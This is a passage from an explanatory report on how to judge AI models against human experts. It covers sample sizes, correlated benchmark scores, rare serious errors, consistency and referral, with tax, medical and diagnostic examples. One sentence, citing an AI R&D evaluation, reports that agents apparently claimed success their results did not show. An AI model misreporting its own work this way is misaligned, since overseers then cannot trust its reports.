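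The trial doesn't provide that evidence, because the interval goes down to 33 per cent. If the model's answers really are equal to the human ones, the firm needs about 200 comparisons for an 80 per cent chance that the whole interval will lie above 40. Showing that the model is neither much worse nor much better takes about 260, because the interval has to fit between 40 and 60. If an inferior answer costs $300 to put right, the margin shrinks from ten points to five, and showing only that the model isn't much worse takes nearly 800.

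The firm must choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could look at the interval, decide that a 17-point shortfall is acceptable, and declare that the model passed.

### Several tasks from one author

The interval of 33 to 63 per cent assumes that the 40 questions are independent, and they may not be. Suppose four advisers each supplied ten questions, and one of them works mostly on inheritance tax and likes short answers. If the model does badly on one of that adviser's questions, it will probably do badly on the others.

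Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number per author, and ρ is the correlation between results on two tasks by the same author. If ρ is 0.2, the 40 questions give as much information as 40/2.8, or about 14, independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 25 to 71 per cent. Even that interval is optimistic, because four authors are too few to estimate ρ well.

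If one adviser had written all 40 questions, they would give about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. More questions from the same person would hardly help, because with ρ at 0.2 the effective number can't exceed 1/0.2, or five. Ernest Davis's twenty handcrafted mathematics problems are good evidence of how a model handles the kind of problem Davis writes, but weaker evidence of how it handles college mathematics in general. Running the model again on the same questions shows how reliably it answers them, but not how well it would answer others.

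People's results also vary from task to task. Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, calls this task specificity in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner. A student may research one legal issue very well and miss the point of a related one. Kane describes how the National Board of Medical Examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable test based on observing medical students with real patients. When two observers rated the same student with different patients, their agreement was no better than chance. The remedy for both people and models is to use many separate tasks from varied sources.

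Even a large sample can be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, whose writers choose numbers that contestants can handle without a calculator. A model's score on a thousand such problems wouldn't show how well it does when the numbers are harder to work with.

### From the questions to the job

Each question in the firm's trial included the relevant facts. An adviser also has to find out what the client forgot to mention and notice when a tax question is really about a divorce. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented uses of AI in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems that did well on benchmarks often weren't reliably useful in practice. These cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the third premise needs its own evidence. The most direct evidence would come from having the model do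 the job under supervision for several months and checking how the clients' affairs turned out.

Examiners face the same problem with people, and have made some progress on it in medicine. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which patients with heart attacks had a 19 per cent lower death rate if their internist or cardiologist held a specialist certificate. In another, internists with exam scores in the top quarter had 17 per cent higher odds than those in the bottom quarter of giving diabetes care that followed the guidelines. These are correlations, and certified doctors may differ from others in ways unrelated to the exam. For licensing exams, researchers can't make the most useful comparison, between people who pass and people who fail, because those who fail never get to practise. Still, many studies have found similar correlations.

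This is surprising because the exams mostly test knowledge and judgment. They don't test whether a doctor listens to patients or works well with nurses, although both affect the quality of care. Margolis and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor could score highly and practise badly, but this seems to be the exception in the studies they cite.

### The hidden premise

People who have the skills an exam tests usually also have the ones it leaves out, and examiners can rely on this. Someone who can apply tax law in an exam has usually spent years in classrooms and offices, where they also learned to question a client and to admit when they don't know something.

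Suppose that, of 100 trainee advisers, 60 pass a written exam, and 54 of those can also run a client meeting competently. Of the 40 who fail, only 16 can. An employer who knows only that a trainee passed can be 90 per cent confident that the trainee can run a meeting, compared with 40 per cent for one who failed. The exam didn't test meetings, so the employer is relying on how often the two skills occur together in trainees. The 90 per cent figure doesn't apply to a language model that passes the same exam, because the model isn't one of the trainees and acquired its skills in a different way.

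Even for people, licensing bodies don't rely on the bar exam alone. Kane describes the exam and law school as complementary, because law schools can assess students over several years and set projects that last for months. Candidates must also pass a character check. Kane concludes that the skills on the exam are "necessary, but not sufficient" for good practice. So when GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, it met only one of several requirements, and licensing bodies rely on the others to cover what the exam leaves out.

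*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) raises a related objection based on measurement invariance, which psychologists check for when they use a test designed for one group on another. A test has this property if it measures the same thing in both groups. Roughly, people with the same underlying ability should have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they belong to. If different questions are hard for models than for people, equal totals may reflect different abilities. Researchers can check for this by comparing results question by question. But passing the check would show only that the test measures the same thing in models and people, not that models with the tested skills also have the untested skills that accompany them in people.

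### Model scores are correlated too

A defender of the wider inference can reply that models' skills are also correlated. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor (an underlying quantity that statisticians infer from how scores rise and fall together) accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks.

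*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that, by comparison, one component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation when people take a range of cognitive tests. Taken at face value, these figures mean that models' skills are more strongly correlated than people's.

The evidence closest to real work comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analyses a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. It covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, with scores on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work or the use of software tools over many steps. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu predicted each work-like score from the configuration's average on the other eleven benchmarks, which explained 77 per cent of the variation. Those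 eleven included the other three work-like benchmarks, which made the prediction easier, and Zhu notes that leaving out all four at once would be a stricter test.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a benchmark score reveals nothing beyond that benchmark. It doesn't rescue the firm's argument, mainly because a correlation between models concerns their order and not their level. Consider these invented scores out of 100:

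| | Written tax questions | Client meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 15 |
| Model C | 80 | 20 |
| Model D | 90 | 25 |
| Typical adviser | 80 | 75 |

The four models' results on written questions correlate perfectly with their results in meetings. Model C matches the typical adviser on written questions, but both it and the best model are far worse than that adviser in meetings. Someone who knew only the written results and the correlation could work out which model would be best in meetings, but not whether any of them would be good enough. Finding that out requires observing some models in meetings, as employers have done with advisers for decades.

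The correlations may also be partly a result of comparing old models with new ones. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the connection largely disappears. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor in Zhu's data. Adjusting for release date lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, although the sample is too small to be sure that it fell. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in an older set of models largely reflected their size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size in that data lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A good deal of correlation remains after either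 adjustment, so progress over time is only part of the explanation.

Krakauer's own results suggest that skills may be less closely correlated among newer models. On four benchmarks, one component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. The later group included only four models, so this is very weak evidence.

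Benchmarks also resemble one another in ways that jobs don't, which is another reason for caution. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models ranked in much the same order on benchmarks meant to measure reasoning as on benchmarks of knowledge, so the scores give little reason to treat the two as separate abilities. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation between benchmarks about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same thing. The collection also leaves out tasks that need a human grader or more than one exchange with the model. A client meeting needs both, so it is one of the tasks we can learn least about from these correlations.

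It also matters why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The firm's inference is fairly safe if the deep explanation is right, but if the contingent one is right, a model could be excellent at everything developers have worked on and poor at something they haven't.

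Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent explanation. The second-largest component in its data separated Claude models from others. The Claude models were relatively good at multi-step computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. A better test would be a new benchmark of an unusual skill. Scores that followed the models' general ranking would favour the deep explanation, but outsiders don't know which skills are unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

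A model that does well on many benchmarks will probably do well on another written task with clear instructions and a checkable result. The correlations are much weaker evidence that it has an adviser's other skills. They don't show that it lacks those skills either, so the firm has to test for them.

### From ability to a decision

Even if the model were as good as an average adviser, the firm would still have to decide what to let it do. It might reasonably let the model draft answers for an adviser to check, but not write to clients directly. The 40 comparisons can support the first use but not the second, because the adviser's check gives the firm a chance to catch mistakes.

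Kane notes that licensing exams need to concentrate on problems that are "uncommon but harmful if missed". The firm's 40 past questions probably contain very few of these. If one question in 200 involves a hidden problem that could ruin a client if missed, a random sample of 40 has an 82 per cent chance of including no such question.

The firm would do better to start with the decision it needs to make and design the trial around it. If it wants advisers to check the model's drafts, it should compare advisers who have drafts with advisers who don't, and count the mistakes that remain in their finished work. If it tests only short written answers, it should make claims only about those. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends the same restraint to anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of competence at work.

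### Why failures show less than successes

A correct answer to a hard tax question shows that a model can answer that question, provided the model hadn't seen the answer before, nobody gave it hints, and nobody picked its one good answer from fifty attempts. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of time, and it might have succeeded with better elicitation.

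Models sometimes fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Bean and colleagues found that 21 per cent of benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can be difficult in itself. They recommend testing that skill separately and letting the model retry. Desai and colleagues compared their 56-benchmark results with those of an earlier project, HELM. The rankings agreed well on ten shared benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the average was only 0.25 on four others that required free-form answers to match a fixed label exactly. HELM had shown the models worked examples and Desai's team hadn't, which probably changed how the models formatted their answers. The figures are rough because only three models were in both projects, but the team thought the problem serious enough to drop those four benchmarks.

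The number of attempts also matters. More attempts and stronger models produced correct answers to nearly all the Leipzig mathematics questions that five models had failed in the first round. The first-round results alone would have greatly underestimated what models could do. Bean and colleagues also mention a study in which a model's best-scoring answers were ones it was unlikely to give, so it could do the tasks but usually didn't.

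A run of failures puts an upper limit on the success rate. If a model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. That is 5 per cent when p is about 0.26, so after ten failures a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 26 per cent. After 60 failures, the limit is about 5 per cent. These limits apply only to the prompt and tools that the tester used, and a different prompt might work the first time.

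Ordinary failures may matter most to the tax firm. If its advisers will type a question once and use the first answer, it makes little difference that an expert could get a better one after an afternoon of experimenting. The firm should test the model the way its advisers will use it. A researcher who claims that models can't do something has a harder job and should report which prompts and tools they tried and how many attempts they allowed.

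More elicitation can also make a comparison unfair in the model's favor. If the firm tries 30 prompts on its 40 questions and reports the best result, it has partly selected for luck, while its advisers had only one attempt. It can avoid this by choosing the prompt on a separate set of questions and then running the model once on the 40.

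## Where general adequacy and expert performance come apart

With enough comparisons, the tax firm could establish that a model usually gives good answers. Whether the firm can rely on the model as it does on an adviser also depends on how bad the other answers are. A model has general adequacy if its output meets a minimum standard on typical tasks, for example if nine in ten answers to routine questions are fit to send. It performs at expert level if its work matches that of a defined group of experts on both typical and hard cases, and if it makes serious errors as rarely as they do.

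To establish general adequacy, a tester needs a standard and a fair sample of everyday tasks, but no human baseline. To establish expert-level performance, the tester also needs experts' results, plenty of hard cases, and enough tasks to count rare errors. A model could beat the average adviser on routine questions and still fall short of expert level because it makes a few terrible mistakes a year.

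Experts differ from merely adequate workers in at least four ways: they make few serious errors, work to the same standard every time, notice problems nobody asked about, and know when to stop or refer a case to someone else. A test of typical, clearly specified tasks can miss all four differences.

### The same outputs rated against two standards

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, show how much the choice of standard matters. They had 41 language models attempt about 12,000 examples of text-based work tasks, then collected more than 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. The raters scored each response from 1 to 9 based on how a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the response needed no edits.

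| Score | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | needs edits or a fresh start | 40.0% |
| 7 | minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

The models succeeded 60 per cent of the time by the minimal standard and 27 per cent by the superior one. Both rates were slightly lower for longer tasks. On the fitted curves, the success rate by the minimal standard falls from about 63 per cent for a one-hour task to 53 per cent for a 40-hour one, and the rate by the superior standard falls from 29 to 23 per cent.

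Among the responses in the table that needed no edits, more than twice as many were better than an average worker's as were barely sufficient, so "just good enough", as people sometimes describe model output, doesn't fit very well. The averages also include many small and old models. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the leading models' success rate by the minimal standard rose from 60 to 70 per cent on tasks that take people an hour and a half. If that pace continues, which Mertens and colleagues treat as a fast scenario, they expect success rates by 2030 of 88 to 97 per cent on the minimal standard and 78 to 91 per cent on the superior standard.

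The top score, 9, means only that a response was better than an average worker's, so the scale can't show whether it reached expert level. The scale also measures how much rework a response needs, not how much harm it could do. A wrong figure that takes ten seconds to correct can harm a client more than a clumsy report that has to be rewritten.

In practice, people edit most of what they get from models. In a survey by Epoch AI, workers used 66 per cent of AI outputs as produced or with minor revisions, but only 6 per cent with no changes, far below the 60 per cent that raters considered usable as delivered. Some of the editing is probably habit, since people edit their colleagues' drafts too. Workers may also be stricter about a report that will carry their own name than raters are about one for an imaginary manager. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality.

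### Rare serious errors

To compare workers by the harm they do, we can calculate an expected loss. For each kind of error, multiply the probability that it happens by what it costs, and add up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + … + pₙ × cₙ

Suppose Priya and Tom each prepare 1,000 tax returns. A marker scores each return out of 100 and deducts ten points for an error of any kind. Priya and Tom each make 100 errors, all in different returns, so both average 99. Priya's errors are all slips that cost $100 each to fix. Tom makes 90 such slips and 10 serious errors, each of which costs a client $9,100.

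| | Slips | Serious errors | Average score | Expected loss per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 100 | 0 | 99 | 0.10 × $100 = $10 |
| Tom | 90 | 10 | 99 | 0.09 × $100 + 0.01 × $9,100 = $100 |

Tom and Priya have the same average score, but Tom causes ten times as much harm. A marker could fix this by taking off more points for serious errors, but the penalty would have to be 91 times as large. The medical rubrics described earlier weighted their criteria from 1 to 5, which is too narrow a range for such large differences in harm. Making the most important criteria compulsory, as the staff engineer benchmark does, works better.

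A trial as small as the tax firm's would probably not reveal the difference either. A tester would have to check about 300 of Tom's returns to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one serious error. If good advisers make a serious error once in 1,000 returns, the tester would have to check about 3,000 of a model's returns and find no serious errors to be confident that the model does at least as well.

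Review reduces the loss, because an error caught in time costs little. If a colleague caught four out of five of Tom's errors of each kind, his expected loss would fall to $20 per return, plus the cost of the colleague's time. The $20 alone is still twice Priya's expected loss without review. It may also be too low an estimate, since serious errors can be harder to catch. Most readers, for example, would have seen nothing wrong with the mathematical proof that omitted the word "almost".

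### Consistency

A model that solves a task 97 per cent of the time can still be unreliable over repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent, and by the 23rd attempt it is more likely than not to have failed at least once. An expert who succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of completing 23 attempts without a failure.

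A model may fail more often on some tasks than on others, and the pattern of failures affects what a user can do about them. If the 3 per cent of failures are spread randomly over all tasks, running the model three times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate to about 99.7 per cent. If the model instead always fails the same 3 per cent of tasks, repetition doesn't help, but users can learn which tasks not to give it.

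*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November, has 544 prompts, some with text alone and some with pictures, covering 20 kinds of elementary skill. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

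The prompts come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a new seed question, which had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They then tested 18 models with repeated attempts.

The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. Given several attempts, all five succeeded at least once in every family. But on average they succeeded on every attempt in only 85.8 per cent of families, with individual models ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families with at least one success and the share with no failures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

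The figure of 85.8 per cent could come from random errors or from particular variants that a model consistently gets wrong. Three per cent of 544 prompts is about 16. If a model always failed 16 prompts, each in a different family, it would lose 16 of the 136 families and score about 88 per cent. A model whose failures were random over four attempts would score about the same.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the remaining wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text and symbols. A firm that sends a model typed questions therefore has less reason to worry about these results than one that sends photographs of receipts.

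The exam is not suited to estimating how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four attempts. People may also make mistakes on the exam, since "easy" means only that most people can do it. Someone answering 544 questions that involve tasks like counting mugs and reading neon signs would presumably lose concentration now and then.

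### Noticing what nobody asked about

A consistent model can still miss the same thing every time. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 tax assignments, has an example. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna qualifies on either date, but only until around the end of August 2027, three years after she moved out. She could lose the exclusion if the sale fell through and took months to rearrange.

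OpenAI's Astra compared the two dates correctly but didn't mention the deadline in any of its five attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus mentioned it in all five. Asking Astra again wouldn't have protected Anna, and she had no reason to ask about a deadline she didn't know existed.

An adviser would mention the deadline because of the expected loss from omitting it. If Anna has a gain of $250,000 and pays tax at 15 per cent, losing the exclusion costs her $37,500. Even if there is only a 2 per cent chance that the sale slips past August 2027 and nobody else warns her, leaving out the deadline has an expected cost of $750, while including it takes one sentence.

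Graders can easily overlook an omission like this. A judge who doesn't know the rule may find the shorter answer, without the deadline, clearer. A rubric catches the omission only if its author thought of the deadline. Surge AI had tax specialists build such problems into the assignments. In one, a company that services silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a log in its files shows crews working in five states. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real client's files, so even a good score on planted problems leaves some doubt about performance on real work.

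Testers should also count false alarms. If a model listed Anna's deadline nineteenth among everything that might go wrong, it would get full credit under a rubric. But Anna would still have to work out which item mattered, and people pay advisers to do that for them.

Surge AI, which chose Anna's case to introduce this benchmark, sells data for evaluating and training models, so it benefits commercially when a benchmark exposes their weaknesses. Five attempts at one question are decent evidence of how Astra handles that question, but they reveal very little about how it handles tax advice in general. Pass rates were low for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 10.8 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95 per cent of the criteria, and without knowing how often practising tax advisers would do that,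 it is hard to say how far the models are from expert level. The order of the top three also means little, because with five attempts at each of the 50 assignments, their scores would correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250.

### Knowing when to stop or refer a case on

In another of Surge AI's cases, a separating couple asked how to divide two retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 told them that they weren't legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate. Surge AI describes this as a plan built on an unverified assumption. An expert who had any doubt about whether they were married would have asked for proof before recommending anything, or sent them to a family lawyer.

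It makes sense to refer a case when the expected loss from continuing is greater than the cost of the referral. If a referral costs $300 and a serious error costs $9,100, a worker should refer any case with more than about a 3.3 per cent chance of a serious error. If the error would cost $100,000, the threshold drops to 0.3 per cent. So besides being right most of the time, the worker has to be able to tell a case with a 1 per cent risk from one with a 5 per cent risk.

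The ability to identify which cases it is likely to get wrong can matter more than a modest difference in a model's accuracy. Suppose two models each make 30 errors when a test requires them to answer all 1,000 cases, so they receive the same score. Each may then refer 100 cases to a person. The first model refers 25 of the 30 cases it would have got wrong, which leaves five errors in the other 900, a rate of about 0.6 per cent. The second refers cases at random, avoids about three errors, and still has an error rate of about 3 per cent.

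Many benchmarks require an answer, or score wrong and blank answers alike as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Penalizing wrong answers encourages caution but can't show a model when caution is needed. In First Proof's third round, where wrong proofs could lose marks, Anthropic's system withheld half of its answers, but some of those it submitted were still wrong.

A model can also refer too many cases. A model that refers every case makes no errors, but only because it answers none. Testers therefore need to report the share of cases a model refers and its error rate on the rest, and compare both with experts' rates on the same cases.

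### Judgment when feedback is slow or costly

Deciding what to mention, when to stop, and which problem to work on takes judgment, which developers find harder to train than coding. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Newsroom America explains that this works well when a program can check the answer, but is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A software test can return a result in seconds, but a research group may need a year to learn whether it chose a promising direction, and even then it won't know how the alternatives would have turned out.

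METR's November 2026 study by Kinniment and colleagues, which updated its time-horizon estimates, also included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff rated the designs. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier. Still, the staff didn't consider any of the designs good enough to use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

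A design could be above the bar and still not be worth using, plausibly because the bar marks a reasonable proposal, while a research group with limited time runs only its best ones. If so, this one task shows the difference between general adequacy and expert performance. METR's staff also know which evaluations they already have and what they need next, so a capable outside researcher might have had trouble satisfying them too.

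The improvement over one year is substantial, but METR has few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast within one model in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

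Research on new training methods involves choosing a direction under uncertainty and running expensive experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which AI agents had to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. The paper's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that the agents also judged their own results poorly.

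Owen and Bye compared the agents with a single published success, which is a demanding standard because most human research projects don't produce a technique that good either. To find out whether the agents are worse than researchers, we would need to know what a typical research team achieves with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper. The result is much stronger evidence that these agents couldn't yet replace the best work in the field.

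The gap also appears in ordinary work at AI companies. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. The investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real task can be before models succeed less than 80 per cent of the time. He estimated about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart would be roughly eleven hours for OpenAI, or 41 times as long, and five hours for Google, or 33 times as long. The size of the difference is uncertain because employees choose which tasks to hand over and may not choose the ones that suit a model best, but a difference this large is hard to explain by choice of tasks alone.

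### Experts also make mistakes

This would be a poor argument against using models if experts were no better, and experts do make serious errors, overlook things and give different answers on different days. METR's skilled contractors succeeded in only about half of their recorded attempts at longer tasks, although many gave up early for the sake of a bonus. ErnestScribbler points out that no contractor succeeded at some tasks, so METR had to estimate how long a person would need.

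Models already outperform people on many well-specified tasks, and are sometimes more consistent too. In Mercor's study, licensed accountants' scores varied widely, while Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score every time. Opus also caught Anna's deadline every time, which human advisers probably would not all do. A tester who compares a model's worst mistake with an ideal expert makes the same kind of error as a developer who compares its best answer with an average student.

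A fair comparison between an adviser and a model uses their expected losses. If an adviser's serious errors cost clients $60 per case on average and the model's cost $40, the model is the safer choice, even if some of its errors look absurd to a person. A generally adequate model may also be enough for someone who can't afford an adviser and would otherwise get no advice.

But errors can be spread differently even when expected losses are equal. Suppose 1,000 clients are in Anna's position. If each has a different adviser, and one adviser in five would miss the deadline, about 200 clients get incomplete advice. If all 1,000 use the same model, then on Surge AI's results either all of them get complete advice or none do, depending on whether the model is Opus or Astra. One flaw in a widely used model can therefore do a lot of damage before anyone notices it. Once someone does, though, a developer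 can correct the model for everyone, which nobody can do for 200 separate advisers.

An adviser and a model can also catch each other's mistakes. If each misses one deadline in five and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. To get that benefit, the adviser has to look for problems independently, because an adviser who starts from the model's draft may check what is there and overlook what it left out.

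## Evidence from medicine and law

Medicine and law are good fields for comparing adequate work with expert work, because mistakes can have serious consequences and researchers have tested doctors and lawyers on the same tasks they give to models. On written medical tasks, the best models now usually outscore general physicians. But models still leave out advice whose absence could seriously harm a patient. In the largest trial with members of the public, people who used a model made no better decisions than people who didn't.

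### Licensing questions

Developers long measured medical models with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The usual English test set has 1,273 questions. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin became the first model to answer all of them correctly, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). OpenEvidence offers its AI tools free to American clinicians.

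A perfect score on MedQA is slightly odd. When Google researchers rechecked the questions in 2024, they judged about 7 per cent unfit for testing because important information was missing, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was defensible. If OpenEvidence marked Darwin against the original answer key, the model must have given the official answer even where it was wrong. That would be easier for a model that had seen the answers in training than for one that reasoned from the case.

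Exam scores were a poor guide to clinical work well before they reached 100 per cent. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) gave models and general practitioners the same tests. The models generally did better on multiple choice, but the doctors did better on clinical cases. The doctors' lead was even larger in taking a medical history, where even the best model, o1-preview, fell short. Those models are old, and current ones might well reverse the result.

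### Answers scored against physicians' rubrics

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, tests written advice instead. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses.

The best original score nearly halved from the full benchmark to the hard subset, and a weaker model's score fell by even more. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4o scored 88.7 per cent on criteria that at least two physicians had validated, 32.0 per cent on the full benchmark and 0.0 per cent on the hard subset. GPT-5 scored 95.7, 67.2 and 46.2 per cent respectively.

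OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored them. Physicians who were shown the models' answers could improve on those from September 2024 models but not on those from April 2025 models. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. A doctor who replies in three sentences because the patient can ask a follow-up question loses points on a rubric with 11 criteria.

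HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later benchmark, uses questions from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own physician-written rubric and a score adjusted for the length of the response. For the human baseline, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

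| Who answered | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians' score of 43.7 mainly shows how much of one doctor's answer matches what other doctors thought an ideal answer should contain, because physicians also wrote the rubrics. It doesn't mean that the physicians got most of the medicine wrong.

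Some of the gaps are also small for a test of this size. If scores on individual cases had a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between two averages over 525 cases would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians would then be borderline significant. The clinicians' version, which adds a clinical search function among other things, leads by 15.3 points, which is far too much to attribute to chance.

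About a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. This probably lowers the models' scores more than the physicians', so the models' lead on everyday questions could be larger than in the table. The other design choices may have helped the models. OpenAI built the benchmark and chose the format, and its own product came first.

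HealthBench's weights are also a matter of opinion. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark based on clinical guidelines, objects that the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria gave no transparent reason for ranking one above another. That makes it hard to tell whether a model that gains five points has become safer or only more thorough.

OpenAI has also published a figure that looks more like an error rate. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tested 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6 per cent of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they didn't. To judge whether this is a good result, we would need to know what was wrong with those 28 and how many of their colleagues' answers the same doctors would have failed.

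OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations without AI or a time limit, and a separate panel compared them with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, above the physicians on every criterion. It also found fewer cases in which the model missed a warning sign or failed to send someone for care. This is good evidence that a current model writes better answers to typical health questions than physicians do without AI. However, OpenAI ran the study and didn't report in its announcement how serious the remaining mistakes were.

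### Diagnosing difficult cases

Models outperform doctors by the widest margin in diagnosis. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that a new Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step.

Microsoft researchers described a diagnostic system in June 2025. They took 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave the solver only a short opening description of each. The solver then had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Their system, running on OpenAI's o3, was right about 80 per cent of the time. Twenty-one practising physicians, who tried a subset of the cases, averaged 20 per cent.

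This design tests more than an exam question does, because the solver has to decide what to find out. But the physicians were generalists, and they worked without colleagues, reference books or web search. The cases came from a journal that had published them because they were unusual, and in practice a generalist would refer most of these patients to a specialist. The study therefore shows that the system is much better at solving unusual medical cases than a generalist working without help. A comparison with experts would need specialists, each working on cases from their own field.

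A collection of puzzles also can't show how often a system diagnoses a rare disease in people who don't have it. Suppose 10,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and ten of them have a particular rare disease. A system diagnoses it in eight of those ten and in 2 per cent of everyone else. That is about 200 false alarms, so only about 4 per cent of the people it flags have the disease. If the same system were tested only on patients with rare diseases, it would score 80 per cent and none of these false alarms would appear.

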